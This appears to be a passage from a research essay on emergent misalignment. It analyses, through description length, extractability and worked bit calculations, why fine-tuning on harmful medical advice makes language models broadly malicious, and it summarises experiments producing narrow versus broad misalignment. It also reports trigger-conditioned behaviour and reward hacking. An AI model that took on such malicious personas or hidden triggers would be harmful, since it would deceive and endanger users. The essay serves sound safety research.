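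The choice of language usually matters less as data accumulates because, as *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) explains, Bayesian updating eventually overrides any difference in prior probability that comes from that choice. But the broad and narrow rules predict the same medical replies, so medical examples don't change their relative odds, which still depend on the choice of language.

### Length given the starting model

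Conditional complexity lets the program consult a second string $y$ free of charge:

$$K(x \mid y) = \min\{|p| : U(p, y) = x\}.$$

For fine-tuning, $x$ is the update and $y$ is the starting model's weights, $\theta_0$. The program doesn't have to contain any information it can look up in $\theta_0$.

An update that makes a model malicious is short only if the model already has the concept of malice. Suppose the starting model represents 65,536 concepts, including malice, each as a direction in a layer with 5,120-dimensional activations. The update can then be an instruction to add direction number 20,417 at a certain strength. Picking one direction out of 65,536 takes 16 bits and giving the strength takes perhaps 8, so the update needs 24 bits plus some fixed instructions. If the model has no direction for malice and nothing from which to assemble one, the update has to specify all 5,120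 numbers in the vector, which takes 40,960 bits at 8 bits per number.

The number of bits needed to specify the gate also depends on what the starting model represents. If the model already represents medicine, the gate takes about 16 more bits, but no separate gate is needed if the model already has a direction for bad medical advice.

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a forum post about chatbots that turn into the opposite of their intended character, applies conditional complexity to characters. It describes a character as a list of traits with a valence for each, such as polite (+0.8) or deceitful (−0.2). The traits are complicated concepts and account for almost all of the complexity, while a valence is a single number or even a single bit. Once training has located a polite and honest assistant, specifying its opposite requires only changing some signs. If this is right, training a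 model to be helpful also makes broad malice simpler to specify. The post relies on theoretical arguments and the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and does not measure complexity.

Conditional complexity can understate how hard a concept is to learn, because it allows the program to do any amount of computation on $\theta_0$. For example, a file encrypted with a 128-bit key has a conditional complexity of only about 128 bits given the encrypted version, yet nobody without the key can read it. Similarly, the weights may contain a concept in a form that gradient descent would never find. A useful measure has to account for how easily a learner can extract the concept from the weights.

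### Probing by description length

Researchers often test what a model represents by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the model's activations. If the probe is accurate, they conclude that the activations encode the property.

The data processing inequality, as Bédard's notes call it, is a theorem that processing a text in any way, including with a language model, can't increase the information the text carries about a label. The activations never hold more information about nouns than the text did, and pretraining can only make that information easier to use, so the amount of information in the activations can't be what matters.

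The accuracy of a probe, a classifier trained on a model's representations, is a poor guide to how easily the information in those representations can be used. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) tested ELMo, an early pretrained language model, on about 950,000 words labelled with 45 parts of speech. It also used a control task in which each word in the vocabulary was given a random label. At ELMo's lowest layer, a probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the true labels and 96.3% on the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo encodes random labels better than parts of speech.

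They therefore measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their main method is prequential coding in blocks. They encode the first 0.1% of the labels with a uniform code, then encode each later block with a new probe trained on everything sent so far. Each block roughly doubles the total number of labels sent.

A feature that the probe learns from a few examples has a shorter code than one it learns only after seeing half the data, even if the final accuracy is the same. A feature with a shorter code is more extractable.

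At the lowest layer the true labels took 173,000 bits and the random ones 302,000, which reverses the ranking by accuracy. At the next layer the figures were 96,000 and 515,000. A second method, which explicitly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, gave 85,000 and 470,000. Voita and Titov also subtracted the final probe's loss from the prequential length and interpreted the difference as the description length of the probe, which is close to the later idea of excess description length. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) proposed using probing to measure inductive bias, meaning the generalisations that a representation favours.

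### Extractability and the rule that fine-tuning picks

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, used these code lengths to predict what fine-tuning would do. They started from a puzzle about BERT, a language model from 2018. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet probes could recover who did what from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. Lovering and colleagues suspected that a fine-tuned model uses whichever feature is easier to extract, unless the data contain enough evidence against it.

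The first test used a small network trained from scratch on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. One feature determined the label, and a second, spurious feature (the sequence contains a 2) usually accompanied it. Counterexamples were sequences with the spurious feature but not the true one. The spurious feature had a code length of about 370 bits. When the true feature was "contains a 1", with a code length of 290 bits, the network made no errors once counterexamples made up 0.1% of the training examples. When the true feature was "the first number equals the last", at about 398,000 bits, the network failed to learn it even with a large share of counterexamples.

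The main experiment used 20 datasets of 2,000 artificial English sentences, each pairing a grammatical rule with a spurious cue such as sentence length or tense. For each dataset, the team computed the ratio of the cue's code length to the rule's and found the smallest share of counterexamples to the cue at which a fine-tuned model became almost perfect. The more extractable the rule was relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, models followed the rule without any counterexamples, even though the cue fitted every training example equally well.

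These are correlations, and Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) comes nearer to a causal test, because it varied the starting model and kept the ambiguous training data fixed. The study fine-tuned 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa, 12 of them pretrained on less data, with three random seeds at each of four data sizes. The 12 versions mostly adopted surface rules, and a preference for linguistic rules appeared only with extensive pretraining. More pretraining changes much more than the extractability of two features, so this study doesn't isolate the cause either.

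Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, extended the test to reinforcement learning. They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had a certain feature and negatively if it didn't. In one task, the true feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious cue was the word "review". Without counterexamples, the more extractable the true feature was relative to the cue, the higher the model's rewards on prompts where the two disagreed. To ignore the cue when it appeared alone, the model needed 1% counterexamples in an easy task, 5% in a harder one and 50% in the hardest.

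Training never included prompts with the true feature alone, and results on those prompts were mixed. More counterexamples clearly helped in one task, but in most of the others the model may have learned each type of training prompt separately. The team left out runs in which training hadn't produced a good policy.

The models in all these tasks had to tell two kinds of example apart, so they needed a feature that separates them, whereas a model fine-tuned only on harmful medical advice has nothing to tell apart. The broad rule needs no detector, so a rule gated on medical topics can't be simpler, however extractable the gate is. Extractability is more useful for predicting how much contrasting data it takes to install the gate. Current models presumably represent medical topics very clearly, so a small number of benign examples on other subjects should be enough.

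### How pretraining sets the cost of a feature

The extractability experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, and they had no theory of why easy features win. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, have since derived one for diagonal linear networks, in which the weight on each input is a product of two trained numbers. They pretrain the network on one task, reset its second layer and fine-tune it on another task until it fits perfectly. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps then reaches the perfect fit with the smallest total penalty, and the penalty on each feature can depend on the weight that pretraining gave it. In one limit, the total is

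$$\sum_d \frac{\beta_d^2}{|\hat\beta_d|},$$

where $\hat\beta_d$ is the weight of feature $d$ after pretraining and $\beta_d$ is its weight after fine-tuning. Features that pretraining used heavily are cheap, and a feature that it never used is infinitely expensive.

This changes the earlier example with a general weight and a medical weight, where plain squared distance gave (½, ½). If pretraining left the general weight at 4 and the medical weight at 1, the penalty is smallest at (0.8, 0.2), and the model's output on non-medical prompts is 0.8. If pretraining left them the other way round, the same fine-tuning data give an output of 0.2 on those prompts.

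The starting model doesn't always matter. With very large initial weights, the penalty returns to plain squared distance and the answer is (½, ½) whatever happened in pretraining. In a third limit, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which also doesn't depend on pretraining. Which penalty applies, and therefore whether the starting model matters, depends on the scale of the weights and on how that scale varies between layers. Anguita and colleagues found that the same quantities affected generalisation in an image classifier and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, but they didn't test language models.

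### Characters as code lengths

The example with 65,536 concepts gave each one a 16-bit name, as if all were equally likely. A better code gives shorter names to more likely items. Bédard's example is a race between eight horses, where the favourite wins half the time and each of four outsiders has a 1 in 64 chance. Three bits are always enough to name the winner, but a code that uses 1 bit for the favourite and 6 for each outsider needs only 2 bits on average. In general, the best length for an item with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$.

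The Bayesian version of the simplicity account applies this idea to authors. Characters that appear often in pretraining text are generally likely, so they have short codes.

Marks and colleagues treat training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character. This evidence can also be measured in bits, so enough of it can outweigh the prior. Suppose the prior favors a helpful author over a malicious one by 10 bits, and a malicious author is twice as likely to write each insecure program. Each example is then worth 1 bit, so ten examples cancel the prior's preference. The insecure-code experiment used 6,000. The prior can decide the outcome only between characters that fit the examples about equally well, such as one who is malicious in general and one who is malicious only about code.

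If that is right, changing the prior should change what the same training does. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a result of this kind from researchers at Anthropic. They had found emergent misalignment linked to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. They then used documents in the style of pretraining text to break the conceptual link between reward hacking and bad behaviour, and the misalignment disappeared. In terms of code lengths, the documents may have given a new character a short code. If a well-meaning assistant that exploits faulty scoring had a code of 16 bits and a malicious one had a code of 10, training would favour the malicious one. Documents that shortened the first code to 8 bits would reverse the result.

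The same reasoning applies to good traits. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite earlier research in which fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated facts, as if it had moved towards a generally truthful character.

How often a type of character appears in text is only a rough guide to its prior probability. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning models on human-written documents didn't reliably produce emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning on synthetic instruction-response pairs with the same content did. A likely reason is that a villain's diary is evidence about its writer, while a reply in the Assistant's place is evidence about the Assistant. If so, the relevant prior is the probability that the Assistant has a certain character, which may differ greatly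 from how often such characters appear in books.

A code for characters also assumes that fine-tuning only selects among them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to portray different characters. In its tests, models answered questionnaires while playing various roles, and they portrayed those roles with less nuance after harmful fine-tuning. An account based only on prior probabilities does not account for this kind of damage. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model also doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character can explain all of the model's behaviour.

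### Common concepts and nearby concepts

One proposal from online discussion of these ideas distinguishes two properties that people tend to conflate when they call a concept "simple". The first, called the measure, is how common the concept is in the model's training data. The second, called the metric, is how far gradient descent has to move the current weights to reach it. On this account, emergent misalignment would occur because the generally malicious character is common in the training data and close to the current weights.

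A character's commonness and its distance from the starting model can both be written as code lengths. Commonness gives $-\log_2 p$, and squared distance gives a length under the normal code of the previous section. The two lengths can rank characters differently. A rogue doctor may be a rarer character than an all-purpose villain, but if an earlier round of training taught the model to play doctors, the rogue doctor may be nearer. Two models with the same pretraining text could therefore learn different characters from the same medical examples if only one had that earlier round. An experiment could separate the two quantities by varying how many documents describe a character while keeping the order of training fixed, and then varying the order while keeping the number of documents fixed.

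The proposal has no rule for how many bits of commonness offset a given distance in the weights. Until someone supplies one, its supporters can explain any result by saying that the resulting character was common enough or near enough.

### When the argument becomes circular

Any account of simplicity relative to a model can become unfalsifiable if researchers infer the model's concepts from the result they want to explain. Delahaye and Zenil describe how someone can "bury" a string's complexity inside the reference machine, so that a tiny program appears to generate it. A researcher who observes broad misalignment and concludes that the model must have had a compact concept of malice is doing something similar. If the model had stayed narrow, the same researcher could have credited it with a compact concept of bad medical advice, so no result would count against the account.

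*Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) points out that it is circular to pick the reference machine by choosing the simplest one. If some other principle picks it, that principle matters at least as much as the preference for simplicity. In fine-tuning, the reference is the starting model, because gradient descent begins there. Researchers can measure what that model represents before they train it, so it is not a problem that simplicity depends on the reference.

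The extractability experiments mostly meet this standard. Lovering and colleagues computed each feature's code length by training a model on that feature alone, without using information about which feature a model relied on when both were available, so the correlation was not guaranteed. But they let all of the model's weights change during this training. The result therefore shows that models tend to rely on the feature they learn faster in isolation. It doesn't show that the update toward that feature is shorter in some independent sense, which would be a stronger finding.

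For emergent misalignment, Nadaf found a set of persona directions in the model before any fine-tuning, which makes it more credible that the broad update is short. Comparing the broad and narrow updates also requires measuring the narrow update's length on the same model with the same encoding, and a fair test would fix both the measure and the prediction in advance. Differences in representation might explain why only 2 of the 12 open models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study became consistently misaligned after training on insecure code. Showing this would require measuring all 12 before training and finding that the broad update was unusually short in those two.

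## A worked calculation of when a broad trait beats a narrow rule

The calculations below use made-up bit counts and feature strengths because we have no measured lengths. They can still show what the simplicity account predicts and which quantities its predictions depend on.

### The price of the gate

Suppose a developer trains a model on 6,000 medical questions with harmful answers. The broad solution takes $L$ bits to describe and the narrow one takes $L + g$, where $g$ is the price of the gate. If both leave a training loss of $D$ bits, the two-part code gives these totals:

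$$\text{broad: } L + D \qquad\qquad \text{narrow: } L + g + D.$$

The broad solution is shorter by $g$. More medical examples increase $D$ by the same amount for both solutions, so adding them never offsets the extra length of the gate. If $g$ is 100 and lengths stand for prior probabilities, the odds in favour of the broad solution are $2^{100}$ to 1, whether the developer uses six examples or 6,000.

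A counting argument gives one reason to expect a positive $g$. As *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* points out, at most $2^k$ predictors can have a description of $k$ bits or fewer. A rule could limit bad advice to medicine, questions about sleep, prompts that contain a comma, or in many other ways, and only a few of these rules can be as short as the broad one. The medical rule could still be one of those few, making $g$ zero or negative, if the starting model already has a feature for bad medical advice.

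Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when an ideal description-length learner should accept a more complex model. The extra complexity is a fixed cost, while better predictions save bits on every example. The learner should therefore switch once the number of examples exceeds

$$N^* = \frac{\text{extra bits to describe the model}}{\text{bits saved per example}}.$$

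Marty and colleagues tested this on networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one version, the digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape, and the networks relied on colour until the training set was large enough. They estimated each clue's description length by shuffling all the other clues and measuring a prequential code. Across the versions they tried, the predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976. The ideal learner switches all at once, but the networks switched gradually.

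In those tasks the complex clue predicts the labels better, so with enough examples it gives a shorter total description. A medical gate saves no bits on medical examples, so $N^*$ is infinite.

### A gate that sometimes fails

A real gate may miss some medical questions. Suppose it fails on 1% of the 6,000 examples, and each failure makes the harmful reply about a million times less probable, which adds 20 bits to the loss. The 60 failures then add 60 × 20 = 1,200 bits to the narrow solution's loss, twelve times the number of bits needed to describe the gate.

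These bits are part of the training loss, so they measure how well the narrow solution fits the data, not how simple it is. A learner with no bias toward short descriptions would still end up with the broad solution, because its loss is lower. A higher training loss for the narrow solution is therefore not evidence that training is biased toward simplicity.

Edward Turner, who studies emergent misalignment, proposed this argument in a LessWrong comment after a reader asked why generally misaligned steering vectors had reached a lower training loss than narrow ones in his team's experiments. He suggested that the reason might be that cross-entropy penalizes rare, large errors severely, but he did not claim to have shown this. In the numbers above, one failure adds as much loss as making 200 other replies about 7% less probable.

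Another participant doubted that the gate would fail, since models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The two-part code supports this objection. If every training prompt is medical, a gate that also opens for dentistry and food safety has no extra loss and still leaves most other behaviour unchanged.

A third participant replied that the problem is the model's confidence. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that is only 95% sure has to hedge. Each hedge adds $\log_2(1/0.95) \approx 0.07$ bits, so if 300 of the 6,000 questions are ambiguous, the total is about 22 bits, well below $g$. If the model instead hedges afresh at each word, and good and bad advice differ on 20 words per reply, the total is about 440 bits. The participant suggested testing whether the model is less confident in its bad advice when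 a question looks less medical.

Zhang and colleagues found that emergent misalignment usually increased as training loss fell. The imperfect-gate argument predicts this, but so does any account in which more training moves the model further from its starting point.

The distinction between fit and simplicity also depends on the code. Suppose the gate fails on 10% of the first 500 examples and never again. Those 50 failures add 1,000 bits to the prequential code, even if the final narrow model fits as well as the broad one. Donoway and colleagues explain that this code has no separate penalty for complexity, so a narrow solution can count as more complex only because its gate takes longer to learn.

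### Adding benign examples

Now suppose the developer adds $b$ questions from other domains with helpful answers. If the broad solution loses 20 bits on each and the narrow solution loses none, the totals become

$$\text{broad: } L + D + 20b \qquad\qquad \text{narrow: } L + g + D.$$

When $g$ is 100, five benign examples save exactly as much description length as the gate adds, and a sixth makes the narrow solution shorter. An ideal learner would therefore learn the narrow solution from a dataset with six benign examples among 6,000 harmful ones, or 0.1%.

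The learner can also leave the model unchanged, which takes no bits to describe. Suppose the starting model has a loss of 20 bits on each harmful reply, $L$ is 1,000, and the updated models fit those replies perfectly. The totals in bits are then as follows.

| Harmful medical examples | Benign examples | No change | Broad | Narrow | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,100 | No change |
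| 60 | 3 | 1,200 | 1,060 | 1,100 | Broad |
| 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,100 | Narrow |
| 6,000 | 3 | 120,000 | 1,060 | 1,100 | Broad |
| 6,000 | 10 | 120,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 | Narrow |

The narrow solution requires enough harmful examples to justify changing the model at all and enough benign ones to justify adding the gate. If a developer replaces harmful examples with benign ones in a small dataset, the model may learn neither the broad solution nor the narrow one.

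An imperfect gate changes the prediction. Failures on 1% of medical examples cost an average of 0.2 bits per example, so with $m$ medical examples the two solutions break even at

$$b = \frac{100 + 0.2m}{20} = 5 + \frac{m}{100}.$$

The number of benign examples needed is 11 for 600 medical examples, 65 for 6,000 and 605 for 60,000. If only the gate's description length matters, this number stays at about five however large the medical dataset is, but if failures matter more, it grows with the dataset. An experiment could distinguish these cases by adding medical examples while keeping the number of benign ones fixed.

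An ideal learner could also use a 400-bit gate that never fails, which gives a shorter total description than the 100-bit gate once there are more than 1,500 medical examples. The number of benign examples needed then levels off at 20. Gradient descent might not find the better gate, and then the number would keep rising.

The benign examples also affect which gate the learner chooses. If they are all about cooking, "give bad advice unless the question is about cooking" fits the data as well as "give bad advice only about medicine". If the cooking exception takes 90 bits and the medical gate takes 100, the ideal learner will choose the exception and give bad financial advice. If the benign examples also cover finance and travel, three exceptions at 90 bits each take 270 bits, so the learner will choose the medical gate. The variety of benign examples should therefore matter as well as their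 number.

A gate can also be wider than the harmful data. *Conditional misalignment* reports that a model trained on benign recipes and poisonous fish recipes seemed aligned on standard tests but gave misaligned answers in contexts related to the sea.

### Conditional behaviour without a separate gate

The calculation treats the gate as an extra part of the update, but a network may not need one. An unconditional update makes the same change for every prompt, for example by adding a fixed vector, while a conditional update makes a change that depends on the prompt. An unconditional update can still produce conditional behaviour, because later layers process the vector together with information about the prompt.

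Wang and colleagues found an example in their experiments with Gemma 3 12B. In the training data, the answer was the risky option if the prompt contained a trigger and the safe option otherwise. They trained a single steering vector and always added it at the last token before the answer. The model made almost no errors on new prompts of the same kind, with or without the trigger.

They suggest that the vector changes the last token's attention queries, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. If the trigger is present, the model would then draw information from it that favours the risky option. When they restored the original queries at the last token in all later layers, the trigger stopped working. This conditional behaviour has been shown only on prompts like the training examples. The model did poorly when they tested whether it could report having a trigger,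 as did models with full adapters.

The gate in this example adds no trainable values, because a conditional and an unconditional behaviour each take one vector. Specifying that vector's values may still take more bits for the conditional behaviour if few vectors produce it.

The length of a rule in English is only a rough guide to the length of the corresponding update. "Be harmful" is shorter than "be harmful if the question is medical", but its update may not be. The single word "flatterer" describes a character whose behaviour depends on the prompt, because a flatterer agrees with whatever the user believes.

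### Smallest weights and graded spread

The ideal learner chooses one solution, but gradient descent can mix them. In the earlier linear model with a general feature and a medical feature, both of strength 1, the nearest perfect fit was half broad. Now let the general feature, which is always on, have strength $c$. The input is $(c, 1)$ for a medical prompt and $(c, 0)$ for any other. To output 1 on medical prompts, the weights must satisfy

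$$c\,w_{\text{general}} + w_{\text{medical}} = 1.$$

Starting from zero, gradient descent again reaches the nearest perfect fit, which is now

$$w_{\text{general}} = \frac{c}{c^2+1}, \qquad w_{\text{medical}} = \frac{1}{c^2+1}.$$

On other prompts the output is $c\,w_{\text{general}}$, so the share of the change that spreads is

$$\frac{c^2}{c^2+1}.$$

The share is 0.5 when $c$ is 1 and 0.9 when $c$ is 3. Even at $c = 3$, the mixture is the smallest solution, with a squared length of 0.1, compared with 1/9 (about 0.111) for the purely broad solution and 1 for the purely narrow one. Smallest-norm learning therefore predicts spread to increase gradually with $c$, as the mixture's share rises only from 0.45 at $c = 0.9$ to 0.55 at $c = 1.1$. A learner that had to choose between the two pure solutions would instead switch completely from narrow to broad as $c$ passed 1.

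Benign examples also have a graded effect if the model can memorise exceptions. Give each training prompt a private feature of strength 1, which no other prompt has. Let $a$ be the share that spreads to new non-medical prompts. If there are many medical examples, the squared length of the weights is approximately

$$\frac{a^2}{c^2} + (1-a)^2 + b\,a^2.$$

The three terms come from the general weight, the medical weight and the private weights that cancel the harmful change on the $b$ benign examples. The sum is smallest when

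$$a = \frac{1}{1 + 1/c^2 + b}.$$

With $c = 3$, the spread compares with the ideal learner's choice as follows.

| Benign examples | Ideal learner ($g$ = 100) | Smallest weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | Tie | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.09 |

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) analyses a similar linear model, in which a shortcut of strength $B$ competes with a more stable feature. Each example also has its own noise, which the model can use to fit exceptions to the shortcut. The paper derives a minimum weight size for solutions that rely more on the stable feature.

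A graded change in a model's scores can look like a sudden switch in its answers. Suppose the odds of a harmful answer start at 1 to 1,024 on all prompts, and training raises them to 1,024 to 1 on medical prompts, a shift of 20 bits. If 30% of this shift spreads to other prompts, the odds there become 1 to 16, and about 6% of answers are harmful. If 70% spreads, the odds become 16 to 1, and about 94% are harmful. The percentage of harmful answers is therefore a poor way to tell graded spread from a choice between two rules.

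When fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear, the change on a new prompt is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training prompts, where similarity is the inner product of two prompts' gradients. In the example above, a medical prompt has a similarity of $c^2 + 1$ to another medical prompt and $c^2$ to a non-medical one, so the share of the change that spreads to non-medical prompts is $c^2/(c^2 + 1)$. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) prove for a squared loss that penalizing distance from the starting weights can keep fine-tuning close to linear. They note that too strong a penalty can hurt performance on the new task.

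Even a linear model can end up with just one of the rules if training minimises the sum of absolute weights, as it does in diagonal linear networks that start from small weights. The two-feature model then becomes entirely broad when $c$ is above 1 and entirely narrow when $c$ is below 1. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) also identifies a regime in which fine-tuning uses only a few of the features learned in pretraining. Vision transformers showed signs of this without any special treatment, so transformers can use features sparsely, although these classified images.

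There is some evidence of graded spread in language models. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the activations of test prompts overlapped with those of training prompts in Qwen models before fine-tuning. The greater the overlap, the more similarly the activations shifted after fine-tuning. At the last token of the prompt, overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in this similarity at layer 32 but only 26% at layer 64, the last layer. Overlap with random directions accounted for less than 5% at either layer.

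Nadaf found that the first step of training predicted how far a model's preference for misaligned answers would later move on different groups of unrelated prompts, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. This was mostly because some groups moved more easily than others whether the model was trained on insecure or educational code, so the correlations do little to explain why harmful data in particular have broad effects.

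## Experiments that train the narrow and the broad solution side by side

Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produces only the broad solution, so researchers need another way to produce a narrow one in the same model and compare the two. In the 2025 research post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda produced the narrow solution by adding a penalty to the training loss. Turner's imperfect-gate argument was an attempt to explain one of their results.

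### Producing a narrow solution

They first fine-tuned a chat model in the ordinary way on 6,000 bad answers to medical questions. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of new medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They had kept two of the data's 12 medical topics out of training, and the model gave bad advice about as often on those two as on new questions from the other ten.

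Adding good advice on other subjects to the dataset didn't produce an effective narrow model, so they changed the objective. They had GPT-4o turn each medical example into a closely parallel one from another domain, such as finance, with both a good and a bad answer. Training then minimised

$$L_{\text{medical}}(\Delta) + \lambda\,K_{\text{other}}(\Delta),$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual loss on the bad medical answers, $K_{\text{other}}$ is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and starting models on the parallel examples, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty applies to bad answers as well as good ones, the model has to keep its original low probability of giving bad financial advice.

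Models trained this way gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So gradient descent can reach a narrow solution if something other than the medical data rules out the broad one.

The team trained broad and narrow versions of a steering vector, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter, each at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. In replies to readers, Soligo reports that adapters in every layer gave similar results. Training an adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 alone could also produce a narrow solution, but the model then gave little bad medical advice.

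The narrow steering vector also produces conditional behaviour without a separate gate. It has as many trainable parameters as the broad one, so any extra description length must come from the values of those parameters.

Turner and Soligo looked for a simple description of those values by tracking how the vectors changed during training. Three directions accounted for 79% of the variation, and a stronger penalty mainly suppressed the largest of the three. But the three directions were not enough to reproduce the misaligned behaviour, so they are not a short description of either solution.

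### Rescaling, noise and removing the penalty

The team called a solution efficient if it reached a low training loss with a small norm. To measure this, they multiplied each finished update by a range of scale factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each one. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the broad solution of the same kind. Turner adds in a comment that the broad vectors also gave more bad advice on medical questions not used in training.

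To measure stability, they added noise to the steering vector or to the adapter's $A$ and $B$ matrices:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y.$$

Here $x$ is the original vector or matrix and $y$ is noise at right angles to it. If $y$ is as long as $x$, then $x'$ also has the same length, by Pythagoras' theorem. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.6$, $x'$ keeps 80% of the original and adds noise 60% as long as the original. At any given noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the broad one in all three kinds of update.

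They then continued training the narrow solutions on the medical data without the penalty. The steering vector and the adapters all returned to the broad solution. Adding the penalty to a finished broad solution eventually made it narrow, which did not surprise the team because the penalty pushes so strongly against broad behaviour.

The broad solution's KL divergence from the starting model was about twice the narrow solution's, on medical questions as well as general ones. The penalty explains the difference on general questions, but it didn't cover medical ones. The two solutions therefore rank in opposite orders by distance in the weights and by KL divergence, as they could in the made-up example of two updates. Turner and Soligo suggest that the model represents misalignment along a direction with an unusually strong effect on later computation. If so, a small step in that direction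 would change the outputs a lot.

### Hidden broad directions and very small datasets

Some models trained with a weak penalty gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the team scaled up the update. These models had learned the broad direction, but too weakly for it to show. Suppose the odds of a misaligned answer start at 1 to 1,024, and the update shifts them by 2 bits, to 1 to 256. A test of 100 answers would probably find no misaligned ones. If the shift grows in proportion to the update, making the update five times larger shifts the odds by 10 bits, to 1 to 1, and half of the answers are misaligned. The comparisons used only models trained with stronger penalties, which did not become misaligned when rescaled.

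This is a problem for experiments that only count misaligned answers, because a model that has learned a weak broad solution may give none. Rescaling is an additional way to check for such a solution, and it takes little compute.

The team also got a narrow solution without a penalty by training repeatedly on very few unique examples, about 4 for a rank-1 adapter and between 15 and 25 for a rank-32 adapter. These models gave much less bad medical advice than the others, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. A rank-1 adapter sometimes became broadly misaligned with only 5 examples.

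A possible reason is that a model can memorise a handful of replies. If memorising each reply takes 200 bits and a general trait takes 1,000, memorising gives the shorter description for up to four examples, and the trait gives the shorter one from six onwards. These bit counts don't explain why the threshold rises with rank, since an ideal learner would switch at the same point regardless of rank. A simpler explanation is that a rank-1 adapter has less room to memorise.

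The choice of examples matters too. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each harmful example contributed to broad misalignment. They then trained on only 59 of the dataset's 5,900 examples (1%), repeating them to keep the number of updates constant. The most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while the least influential 1% produced hardly any. So using a small dataset is not enough to keep a solution narrow.

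### What the comparisons measure

The broad solution's lower training loss is weak evidence that it is simpler. Ordinary training minimises only the medical loss, while penalised training must also keep the penalty low, so a well-optimised broad solution should have a medical loss at least as low as the narrow one's. A reader of the post similarly argued that if a narrow update had a lower loss, ordinary training could in principle have found it. An imperfect gate would also raise the narrow solution's loss.

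The difference in norm is more informative, but it needs a control because, in the linear model, every exact fit other than the one gradient descent reaches has a larger norm, whether or not it contains a gate. Researchers could train another broad solution under an equally strong penalty on something unrelated, such as changes in how the model formats its answers. If that solution were also larger and more fragile, the penalty would be the cause, not the gate.

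The noise test partly repeats the norm test because the noise is proportional to the size of the update. At the same $\varepsilon$, a narrow update 1.5 times as long as the broad one would receive 1.5 times as much noise. If loss grows with the square of the noise, the narrow solution's loss would rise 2.25 times as much, even if both solutions were equally sensitive to noise of a fixed size.

Stability has some connection to description length, because a number that can move by 0.1 without harm needs one bit less precision than a number that can move by only 0.05. Halving the tolerance of all 5,000 values in a vector would add 5,000 bits. But a few very sensitive directions could raise the average loss under random noise just as much while adding far fewer bits.

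Turner and Soligo measured norm and stability, but neither measure gives a number of bits. A more direct test would be to round the narrow and broad updates to fewer and fewer levels, as Zhu and colleagues did with an adapter trained on maths, and compare the file sizes at which the medical loss starts to rise.

The return to the broad solution looks like strong evidence that training prefers it. Part of the result follows from the method, however. Once penalised training has settled, the gradient of the whole objective is zero, so

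$$-\nabla L_{\text{medical}} = \lambda \nabla K_{\text{other}}.$$

When the penalty is removed, the first step of gradient descent goes in the direction in which KL divergence on other domains grows fastest. The exception is when the gradients of the medical loss and the KL divergence are both zero, in which case the model stays where it is. The experiment shows that this narrow solution was not a stationary point of the medical loss alone, though another narrow solution might be. The method doesn't guarantee that training will continue until the model is fully broad, so that part of the result is evidence that training tends toward the broad solution.

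The dataset may also favour a broad trait. GPT-4o generated the bad answers under a shared system prompt with instructions to make the misalignment subtle, narrow and plausible. One reader suggested that a model can fit such data by learning a two-sentence instruction, whereas a conditional policy would need a slightly longer one. But synthetic data can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and found that the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment. The most upvoted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree, which suggests that some of the effect doesn't depend on harmful content.

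### Better specimens of the narrow solution

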